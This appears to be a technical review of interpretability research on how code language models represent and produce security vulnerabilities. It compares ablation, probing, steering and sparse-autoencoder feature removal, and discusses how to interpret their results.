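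The experiment also does not identify the most influential heads in the model, because it left out the other 768. Yan and Yao acknowledge that removing heads one at a time misses interactions between them and that other replacement values could refine the ranking. The study did not test specificity, for example by measuring the same heads on pairs of programs that differ in something harmless.

### Steering at the heads from each ranking

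If the removal experiment found heads that control security, intervening on them should change the programs the model writes. Yan and Yao tested this with steering. For each head, they subtracted its average output on vulnerable programs from its average output on safe ones, and added the resulting vector while the model wrote code. They did this once at the heads with the most accurate probes and once at the heads that ranked highest in the removal experiment.

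Each cell of the table gives the vulnerability rate, the correctness rate and the joint score, in per cent.

| Weakness | No steering | Heads ranked by probe | Heads ranked by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 / 48.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 / 50.6 | 27.1 / 54.3 / 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 / 40.7 | 52.9 / 90.2 / 42.4 | 17.6 / 78.4 / 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 / 12.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 / 14.0 | 33.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 |
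| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 / 38.8 | 9.8 / 55.2 / 49.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 / 20.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 / 54.0 | 19.6 / 54.9 / 44.1 |

Steering at the ablation-ranked heads gave a lower vulnerability rate than steering at the probe-ranked heads for all five weaknesses. The average reduction was 20.8 points, compared with 8.8 for the probe-ranked heads. Yan and Yao conclude that probing shows where the model encodes the distinction between safe and vulnerable code, while ablation shows what drives the model to write one or the other.

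Most of this advantage comes from cross-site scripting, where the ablation-ranked heads led to 18 fewer vulnerable programs out of 51. For the other four weaknesses, the differences were 6, 5, 2 and 1 programs. On an exact sign test, a difference of five or fewer cannot be significant at the 5% level, and a difference of six is significant only if no program changed in the opposite direction.

The heads ranked by probe had a better joint score than those ranked by ablation for path traversal, code injection and unsafe deserialization. Across all five weaknesses, both rankings averaged 42.2%, compared with 32.3% without steering. A simpler method, steering the whole residual stream at the layer with the best probe, averaged 43.6%. On this measure, choosing heads by ablation brought no overall benefit when Yan and Yao steered with a single direction.

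The pattern could arise if the heads ranked by ablation have more influence on the code in general. Intervening on them would then change security more but also break more programs, and correctness did fall for four of the five weaknesses.

The two columns also reflect different settings. For each ranking and weakness, Yan and Yao tried different numbers of heads and steering strengths, then reported the setting with the best joint score on the test tasks. For cross-site scripting, the selected strength was 1 at the probe-ranked heads and 2 at the ablation-ranked heads. Some of the gap in vulnerability rates may therefore come from weaker steering at the probe-ranked heads. Comparing both rankings at the same settings, or at equal correctness, would isolate the effect of the choice of heads.

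The paper states that neither of its two controls, a random direction and a random set of heads, lowered the vulnerability rate, but it gives no numbers.

Safer code can also result from changes that do not involve the steering direction. Yan and Yao took prompts where adding a security hint had turned a vulnerable program into a safe one, and measured how the hint changed the output of the top-ranked head. The change was almost perpendicular to the steering direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.02 for every weakness. So steering along this direction can make code safer even if the model does not use it when following a hint.

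### Steering with two directions

To stop safety steering from breaking programs, Yan and Yao added a second direction for correctness. They call the method DuoSteer. The correctness direction comes from about 400 pairs per weakness in which both programs are safe but only one works, so the difference between them should reflect correctness alone. A separate removal experiment ranked the heads by their effect on correctness. During generation, each selected head's output *z* becomes

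$$z' = z + \alpha_s \frac{v_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma} + \alpha_c \frac{v_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each entry of the head's output, and α_s and α_c set the two strengths. A head that appears in only one of the two rankings' top groups receives only that term.

| Weakness | Vulnerability rate | Correctness | Joint score, no steering | Joint score, DuoSteer | Joint score, settings chosen on other data |
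|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 30.0% | 61.4% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 3.9% | 82.3% | 40.7% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| Code injection | 37.2% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Certificate validation | 7.8% | 60.8% | 38.8% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0% | 94.1% | 20.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The last column shows the results after Yan and Yao chose the settings again using 100 separate pairs for each weakness, which addresses the objection that they tuned the method on its own test. The average joint score fell from 57.9% to 55.0%, still far above the 32.3% without steering. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between probe-ranked and ablation-ranked heads.

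CodeQL flagged 33 of 51 programs (64.7%) for unsafe deserialization before steering and none after. The Wilson interval for zero out of 51 reaches 7%. The model generated these programs by always picking the most probable token. With random sampling, DuoSteer's joint score for this weakness was only 39.6%, though the unsteered model also did worse, at 9.7%. The gain in correctness without sampling also appears in the benchmark's own tests, where the share of tasks passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2%.

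Yan and Yao suggest that deserialization is easy to steer because its fixes are so alike. In most pairs, the safe program replaces a function such as Python's `pickle`, which can execute code while loading a file, so the average difference between safe and vulnerable programs describes one consistent change. In the path traversal pairs, more than half of the fixes fit no single pattern, so the average mixes many kinds of edit. Across the five weaknesses, the share of pairs with moderate restructuring had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the change in vulnerability rate after single-direction steering. With only five weaknesses, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

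DuoSteer failed on path traversal. Two fewer of the 70 programs were vulnerable, but correctness fell by 11.5 points and the joint score was lower than the unsteered model's, though that decline could be due to chance. Path traversal is also difficult for methods that work through the prompt. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, lists it among the weaknesses that are hard both to prevent with hints and to repair afterward.

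It is unclear why a correctness direction should also make code safer. For cross-site scripting, adding it lowered the vulnerability rate from 17.6% to 3.9%. Yan and Yao propose that where the correctness and safety directions point slightly apart, the correctness direction has a small component towards safety. But they report a negative cosine between the two for cross-site scripting, which means the component points away from safety. Their explanation also predicts a benefit for path traversal, but DuoSteer left the vulnerability rate there higher than safety steering alone did.

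They also describe the heads for safety and the heads for correctness as largely separate, because the top 32 heads for each had between 2 and 10 in common for three weaknesses, and the top 64 had 16 and 25 in common for the other two. If both groups came from the same 256 candidates, random selection would give an average overlap of 4 heads out of 32 and 16 out of 64. Four of the five overlaps are at least that large, so they don't show that the model uses largely separate heads for safety and correctness.

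Yan and Yao repeated the removal and steering steps on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with 2,500 new pairs. DuoSteer raised the joint score for all five weaknesses, by 4.7 to 20.1 points, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly significant on its own. For path traversal, the vulnerability rate fell from 28.6% to 25.7%, again a drop of two programs out of 70. The replication supports the steering method but doesn't test the claim that probes identify the wrong heads, because they did not steer at probe-ranked heads in Qwen.

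### A failure at the final layer

Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, trace insecure code to the model's final layer. They observe that models that write insecure code can identify and explain the same vulnerability when asked, and call this the Format-Reliability Gap. In their account, the model represents security from its earliest layers, but this information has no effect until the final layer, where it competes with the demand for well-formatted output. Adding a steering vector for each type of vulnerability cut insecure code by up to 74%. The study covered five models from three families and six types of vulnerability.

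A model's ability to explain a flaw afterwards is limited evidence about what it represented while writing, because the dangerous line is in its input during review but was not yet there when the model chose it.

In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, Sandoval (2026) describes the internal evidence as a trace of security-relevant representations through the network. Sandoval leaves open how stable the single-layer account is across architectures and scales. In a second post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026), Sandoval adds that localization can be partial and steering can drift.

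A common tool for following a prediction through the layers is the logit lens. The model normally converts the residual stream into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here *h*ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W*_U is the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

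Suppose a prompt ends at `WHERE owner =` and the lens gives these invented readings for a 32-layer model:

| After layer | Question mark | Quotation mark |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 24 | 8% | 15% |
| 31 | 55% | 40% |
| 32 | 25% | 70% |

It would be natural to conclude that security information does nothing for most of the network, then starts to favour the placeholder, and loses to something else at layer 32. The readings do not establish this, because information can affect later layers before it affects token scores. Take a stream with three entries, where the second entry is the score for a question mark and the third is the score for a quotation mark. An early layer writes the fact that the text comes from a user into the first entry:

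$$h = (3, 0, 0)$$

The lens gives both tokens a score of zero. A middle layer then copies the first entry into the second, so the stream becomes (3, 3, 0) and the question-mark placeholder receives 95% of the probability shared by the two tokens. Under the lens, the information in the first entry appears inert until the middle layer acts. But ablating that entry before the middle layer would leave both scores at zero and remove the preference for the placeholder.

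*PatchLens* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Barez and colleagues classify the logit lens as correlational for this reason.

The lens can also misread the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two older model families. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, applies a small trained translation to each layer's output before converting it into scores. Its readings are better, but they still don't show which information the model uses.

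A secure token might also appear late because it is rare. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens dominate the readings from early layers and rarer tokens suited to the context replace them in deeper layers. A researcher could check this by comparing secure tokens with equally rare tokens unrelated to security.

### Testing the final-layer account by ablation

If the middle layers do not use the security information, hiding it from them should make no difference. A researcher could project the security direction *w* out of the stream after an early layer, keep it out through the middle layers, and restore it just before the final layer:

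$$h'_{31} = h_{31} + (c - h_{31} \cdot w)\,w$$

where *c* is the amount of *w* at that point in the intact run. If the information was inert, the final layer receives almost the same input as before and the model writes the same code. If the vulnerability rate changes more than it does for random directions of equal variance, the middle layers were using the direction. Simply deleting it would not separate these cases, because the final layer would lose it too. A null result would apply only to this direction, since the middle layers could still read the information from another.

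The claim that the final layer overrides security needs a different test. If the claim is true, replacing that layer's output with its mean should make the code safer, and doing the same at the layers just before it should not. Since replacing the final layer's output may also break the code, the comparison would have to include parse rates and functional tests.

Successful steering at the final layer can't replace these tests. If a researcher adds a vector *v* to the stream after the last layer, the token scores change by about

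$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx \alpha\,W_U v$$

ignoring the rescaling step. This gives certain tokens a fixed bonus wherever they could occur. A bonus of 2 for the question mark multiplies its odds against the quotation mark by about 7. The code would become safer even if the insecure choice had originated in layer 10.

### Security directions in the middle layers

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B a secure and an insecure version of the same code as options A and B. They computed a security direction from the difference in activations between the two answers, then added it at each layer in turn. Adding the direction changed a large share of the model's choices at layers 13 to 15 but had little effect in early or late layers.

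The weak effect in late layers may come from the design of the test. The secure version was option A in about half of the prompts and option B in the rest. A vector added after the last layer can raise the score of "A" or "B" by a fixed amount, but it cannot favour whichever letter is secure in a given prompt. Steering must happen earlier for later layers to turn a preference for security into the right letter. When the model writes code, some tokens are themselves safer than others, so late steering can work. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, and neither establishes which layers determine the choice.

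Several other measures also give different locations.

| Study | Measure | Where the result points |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yao, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe accuracy by layer | Layers 9 to 11, or the last layer, depending on the weakness |
| Yan and Yao, same model | Zeroing single heads | Scattered across layers |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Steering a choice between two programs | Layers 13 to 15 |
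| Sandoval and colleagues, five models | Following representations through the layers, and steering | Final layer |

The forum post *A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in Phi 1* also points to late layers. In Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model, it found that layers 21 to 23 contributed most to the scores of tokens typical of SQL injection. It used logit attribution, which counts only what each layer adds directly to a token's score. This method favours late layers because it leaves out any influence an early layer has through later ones. Huang and colleagues, however, found that probes often detect vulnerability less accurately near the output. The same model can show both a late effect on token scores and an early peak in probe accuracy.

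Steering produced modest gains when Wendlinger and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to writing code. They computed one direction from 50 Python examples and tested it on 91 prompts in Python and C/C++. Adding the direction raised the share of programs that were both secure and functional from 49.7% to 52.9% for Llama and from 52.8% to 60.3% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Subtracting it, which should make code less secure, lowered DeepSeek's score to 47.3% but raised Llama's slightly, to 50.6%. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama had been easier to push towards the insecure option than towards the secure one, so the direction's effect on choosing between programs does not predict its effect on writing them.

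Another repair method from 2026 comes closer to removal. It finds representations that contribute to vulnerable code and modifies them when Llama 3.1 begins to use them. Security improved by about 15% across 30 types of vulnerability. Buffer overflows fell by 43% and SQL injections by 30%, but weak random number generation fell by only 11%. The researchers conclude that models learn vulnerable patterns and actively use them when writing code. Suppressing such a pattern tests that claim more directly than adding a security vector does, because it targets something already in the model. However, modifying a representation can also add new information. Replacing the same representations with their mean values, and comparing the result with equally large changes to unrelated representations, would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the vulnerable pattern.

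## Removing learned features

The features in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary are natural candidates for removal because each may correspond to a concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported a feature for insecure code in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. To find it, they recorded which features were active on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then fitted a linear classifier to see which ones distinguished the two. The feature was active on security vulnerabilities in code and on images of people getting past security measures.

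They then clamped the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value, while Claude completed a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. At five times the feature's highest observed value, the line that reserves the memory changed:

```c
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);   // Claude's usual output
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));       // with the feature clamped
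```

The text has 13 characters, and C adds one more byte to mark the end. The altered line reserves only 13 bytes, so the copy writes one byte past the end of that memory, which is a buffer overflow. The altered program also never releases the memory.

Raising the feature was therefore enough to produce an overflow on this prompt. The experiment does not show that the feature is necessary for Claude to write insecure code, because Templeton and colleagues only raised it. Removing it on this prompt would have had no insecure behaviour to stop, since Claude's usual program was safe. To test necessity, researchers would take prompts on which Claude writes overflows without steering, set the feature to zero and count how many overflows remain.

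The feature also activates on discussions of vulnerabilities, so setting it to an extreme value might make Claude produce the kind of flawed program that a security tutorial would show.

Templeton and colleagues came closer to a removal test with another feature in the same model, one that was active on many kinds of bugs. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable, Claude predicted the output that the corrected program would have given. But an SAE feature never falls below zero on its own, so a negative clamp pushes against the concept as well as removing it. Clamping the feature to zero would test whether Claude needs it to notice the bug.

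### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE has an encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from those measurements. For a residual stream vector *h*:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is the vector that detects it, *d*ᵢ is the direction it writes, and *b*ᵢ and *c* are constants. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, with λ setting the size of the penalty:

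$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Other designs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels, in which the encoder detects features and the decoder generates them. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text that activates it, which depends on the encoder vector *w*ᵢ, but an ablation subtracts along the decoder vector *d*ᵢ. A label that accurately describes what a feature detects can therefore mispredict the effect of removing it.

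The reconstruction error is *e* = *h* − *ĥ*. The SAEs for Claude accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in *e*. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, measured how much this error can affect a model's output. They trained tiny transformers on artificial languages until over 99% of the generated strings were valid, then replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions. With the best SAE configuration for each language, nearly all arithmetic expressions and 92% of simple English sentences were still valid, but only 50% of bracket sequences were, so the error for brackets contained information that the model needed.

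Feature subtraction avoids this damage because it keeps the error *e*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also avoids it by computing *e* on the intact run and holding it fixed, so inserting the SAEs changes nothing until the researcher ablates a feature.

Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error also keeps any information it contains about the concept under test. The training penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate activations, which is called shrinkage. If the residual stream holds 3 units of "this query joins strings" along the feature's direction *d*, but the feature's activation is only 2.4, subtracting the feature leaves 0.6 units, which may be enough for later layers to use. Training a new probe on the ablated activations, as Jiang did for probe directions, would reveal the remainder.

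Zero is a less arbitrary replacement for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are already at exactly zero on any given token. In Claude's dictionaries, which had a million or more features, fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. Mean ablation would add a little of the feature at every position where it is normally inactive.

### One concept, several features

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern they call feature splitting.

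A security concept could split in the same way. One feature for queries built from joined strings might become separate features for Python's plus sign, Python's formatted strings and PHP. Removing the plus-sign feature could then stop the model from joining queries with a plus sign but not from building them in the other ways. The overall vulnerability rate would barely change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. Features with related meanings tend to have similar directions, so the researcher can look for features with similar directions and remove them together.

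A general feature can also be inactive in particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. If a general "joined query" feature is inactive on programs that use formatted strings, subtracting it from the model's activations on those programs changes nothing.

Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and they estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A rare weakness such as unsafe deserialization may therefore be missing from a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size for Gemma-2-2b, even if the model represents it through a combination of other features.

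Even the same data and design can give different dictionaries when training starts from different random values. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite earlier work in which the overlap between standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30%. They measure consistency by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one and averaging how closely their directions agree:

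$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\, \max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_j) \rvert$$

A score of 1 means that every feature has an exact counterpart in a second run. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language model activations. In an artificial test where the true features were known, TopK SAEs matched them with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. The choice of design clearly helps, but with an average of 0.80, some individual features may still have no close match in a second run. Song and colleagues point out that researchers who ablate features assume the features are stable, usually without checking.

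### Features that predict bugs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to predict bugs without intervening on the model. They ran buggy and patched versions of Java functions through GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B, selected the features whose activations differed most between the buggy and patched versions, and trained random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) on them.

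| Dataset | Bugs | Language model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | GPT-2 small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, with inserted bugs | 162 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

The best score comes from the smallest dataset, whose 90 bugs give 180 functions. A fifth of these, 36, were in the test set, so an accuracy of 89% would have a 95% interval of about 75% to 96%. Calling every function buggy would also score 0.67 on HumanEval, as on the balanced PrimeVul test. Most of the bugs are probably ordinary mistakes, too, such as a stray slash added to a database address.

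Melo and colleagues caution that their features may reflect superficial patterns in the input. They cite earlier work where SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about bugs, so repeating the experiment on one would show how much of the score comes from the text alone.

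A high probe score does not show that the language model uses the features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point about a toy model in which the dictionary recovers the known features perfectly.

Menon and colleagues found features that tracked a concept closely without affecting what the model wrote. In their arithmetic language, one feature was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish a string. When they set it to zero, its maximum or minus its maximum, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions in all four examples they report. A feature for adjectives likewise had no visible effect on the model's sentences. The model must keep some kind of count to finish its strings correctly, so other features or the reconstruction error probably carried the count.

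A feature's activity is also a poor guide to whether to remove it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and ablated each active feature in turn. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by a gradient estimate. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

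Reading activations at only one position can miss important features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which removing a feature had a non-negligible estimated effect. In 213 of them, the feature was never active at the final token, the only position the probe read.

### Removing a code-correctness direction

The closest case to a full ablation study of a code feature concerns correctness, not security. Tahimic and Cheng's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025) reports that removing one direction from Gemma-2-2b's weights broke 83.6% of the programs the model had written correctly.

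They gave the model short Python tasks, each with a description and three tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt and looked for features that were active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. The "correct" feature they selected, in layer 16, was active 22 percentage points more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. They chose an "incorrect" feature in layer 25, the last layer, by the opposite rule.

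For each feature, the researchers used weight orthogonalisation to prevent any part of the model from writing that feature's direction. As a control, they also removed the direction of a layer 1 feature that did not distinguish correct from incorrect programs. Separately, they steered the model by adding the "correct" direction. The table shows the reported percentages and the program counts inferred from them. Totals of 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs reproduce all the reported percentages.

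| Intervention | Correct programs broken, of 116 | Incorrect programs fixed, of 272 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "correct" direction | 97 (83.6%) | |
| Remove the "incorrect" direction | | 6 (2.2%) |
| Remove the control direction | 22 (19.0%) | 15 (5.5%) |
| Add the "correct" direction | 17 (14.7%) | 11 (4.0%) |

The gap between 97 and 22 broken programs is far too large to be chance, so the model clearly depends on the "correct" direction for something. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. They report that the model produced comments or nothing at all instead of working programs. The comments were relevant to the task, which they take as a sign that the model had still identified what the task required.

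This makes it doubtful that the direction represents correctness. A model that had lost only a representation of correctness should still write code, but with more mistakes. Writing no code suggests that it had lost the ability to start or format a program. The feature's effect on the output supports this explanation, since it mainly raises the scores of spaces, tabs and comment symbols. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function, so a model that cannot produce the right spacing cannot write a working function. The prompt also ended with the comment `# Solution:`, and a model that has trouble starting a line of code might continue the comment instead.

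Tahimic and Cheng selected the feature at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written a program that could be right or wrong. The feature could therefore track how easy the task is, or how ready the model is to start writing code, rather than whether the code will be correct.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the ablated model the first lines of the function, including an indented one, and letting it write the rest. If most programs then pass their tests, the model needed the direction mainly to start the function. The researcher could also show the model fixed correct and incorrect programs with the same formatting, and measure whether the ablation changes its preference between them. In a security study, the same ablation would have looked successful, because it would have cut the vulnerability rate to almost zero.

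The experiment is also weak because it used only one control, a feature from layer 1, while the tested feature came from layer 16. Removing even the control feature, which seemed irrelevant, broke 19% of the correct programs, so weight edits of this kind do considerable general damage. Matched controls should come from layer 16 and include other formatting features.

If the "incorrect" direction caused errors, removing it should have fixed them. Removing it fixed 6 programs, while the control fixed 15, which shows that an unrelated disturbance can fix some programs. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that they did not find an effective feature for incorrect code. Adding the "incorrect" direction made the model repeat the digit 8, and the tokens it promotes are mostly versions of "eight". Adding the "correct" direction fixed 11 programs but broke 17, so steering every program this way would have lowered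 the number of correct ones.

Their claim that another feature reliably predicts errors is weak for a different reason. The feature's F1 score was 0.821, but flagging every program as incorrect would have scored 0.824, because about 70% of the programs were incorrect. The reported precision and recall imply that the feature flagged about 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones.

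### Deleting features for single words

The effect of removing a feature is easier to judge when we know what to expect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, therefore studied features that are active almost only on one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". Deleting such a feature should lower the model's score for that word. They searched 3.9 million features from six models and three sparse autoencoder (SAE) families, each a set of SAEs trained in a similar way.

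One experiment subtracted each single-word feature's contribution wherever the feature was active and measured the change in the word's logit at the model's output. The controls were random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the ablated feature's. The logit fell significantly more than in the controls in 178 of 208 conditions, each of which was one layer of one model with one SAE family.

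| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
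| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Deleting learned features mostly had real but tiny effects. A fall of 0.0024 in a word's logit lowers its odds against any unaffected alternative by about 0.24%. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a substantial median effect, a 31% fall in the odds. Deletions near the output had larger effects, while early deletions disturbed later layers more. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average logit fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

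For the last column of the table, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer where they had deleted the feature. They define recovery as the share of words whose rank stayed within twice its previous value. Because recovery reached 96% to 98% with LlamaScope, they describe that family's features as locally redundant. But they measured it before any later layer had run, so no other component could have compensated for the deletion. A high figure means that the rest of the residual stream at that layer already promoted the words.

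A word can also keep its rank even when its final logit falls a lot. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share of words that kept their rank, but also by far the largest median fall in the final logit. It would therefore be misleading to call its features redundant when asking whether the model's output depends on them.

Cho and colleagues present the contrast between LlamaScope and GemmaScope as a difference on the same base model, but they ablated LlamaScope features only in the Llama and DeepSeek models, and GemmaScope features only in the Gemma models. The difference could therefore come from the language models as well as from the SAEs.

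Their comparison of GemmaScope with BatchTopK is stronger evidence because they used both on the same two Gemma models. Across 627 pairs of features for the same word, deleting the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers much more than deleting the GemmaScope one, but the shares that kept their rank were almost equal, at 67.5% and 65.6%. The effect of deletion could differ greatly within a pair. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that word's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and 2.72 with BatchTopK.

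Training settings affect the result even within one SAE design. In four TopK SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.152 when 25 features could be active at once, but only 0.036 when 100 could. When more features can be active, several may together do what one would otherwise do alone. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

For words from code and mathematics, such as `createElement`, GemmaScope and BatchTopK agreed closely on how many later layers a deletion disturbed in 93% of 183 pairs, compared with 29% of 85 pairs for function words such as "the". This is mildly encouraging for code research, but the 183 pairs covered only 44 different words. A feature for a function name is also much simpler than one for a vulnerability, which depends on how several parts of a program fit together.

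### A security feature from one SAE

If removing a feature makes a model write fewer vulnerable programs without breaking its code, and matched controls do not have this effect, the result holds even if the SAE does not describe the model faithfully. The researcher subtracted a particular vector from the model's activations, and the model's behaviour changed. The researcher used the SAE only to choose which vector to subtract and at which positions. The feature's label, the size of the effect, and the claim that the model has a single unit for the concept may not carry over to another SAE.

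A null result is much less informative than a positive one. The concept may have split into several features, part of it may remain in the reconstruction error, or the feature may be inactive on the test programs. Researchers should at least check how often the feature is active on those programs.

Repeating the ablation with a second SAE helps separate these cases. The researcher can match features by direction and by their activity on the same new programs. Matching by direction must account for sign, because the absolute cosine used in the consistency score treats a feature and its exact opposite as equally good matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had to correct this error in its steering code.

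In this invented example, SAEs A and B come from the same layer of one model:

| Features removed | Vulnerable programs | Working programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% |
| One feature from SAE A | 22% | 69% |
| Its closest match in SAE B | 38% | 70% |
| The closest match and five neighbours in SAE B | 21% | 68% |
| Six matched control features in SAE B | 39% | 69% |

A study that used only SAE B and removed only the closest match would have reported almost no effect. Removing the neighbours as well shows that SAE B had spread the same information over several features. If removing them had also left the rate near 40%, the researcher would have to find out what else the feature from SAE A contains, such as a coding style that often accompanies unsafe queries.

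## Reading the shape of a sweep curve

A sweep that removes progressively more parts of a model produces a curve, and different mechanisms can produce the same curve. The table gives invented examples of six common shapes. Each number is the percentage of a behaviour that remains after researchers remove the top-ranked heads.

| Shape | 0 heads | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
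| Flat | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Early cliff | 100 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Steady decline | 100 | 94 | 88 | 76 | 52 | 4 |
| Plateau | 100 | 75 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Delayed cliff | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 15 | 10 |
| Fall and recovery | 100 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 65 | 85 |

On a graph of the removal's effect, instead of what remains, the last row would be a rise followed by a fall.

### Flat curves

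The simplest explanation for a flat curve is that the model does not use the removed parts. It is also possible that other parts do the same job, that the removal left the information in place (which a newly trained probe would reveal), or that the measure was already near the end of its scale. If the intact model writes a weakness in only 2% of its programs, removing a head that causes it can lower the rate by at most 2 percentage points. This is a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of a scale. Researchers can check for both by ablating a part they already know matters and seeing whether the measure changes.

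A sweep that counts changed answers can also miss contributions that are too small to change an answer alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 85.5% of the examples whose answers changed, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. Single removals still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the curve from a one-at-a-time sweep would look much flatter when plotted by changed answers than by logit margin. In PaliGemma 3B, this was true of only 35.3% of the examples whose answers changed, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

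Researchers distinguish a redundant part from an irrelevant one by removing the part again after removing those it might replace. Removing an irrelevant part would still have little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ran this test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

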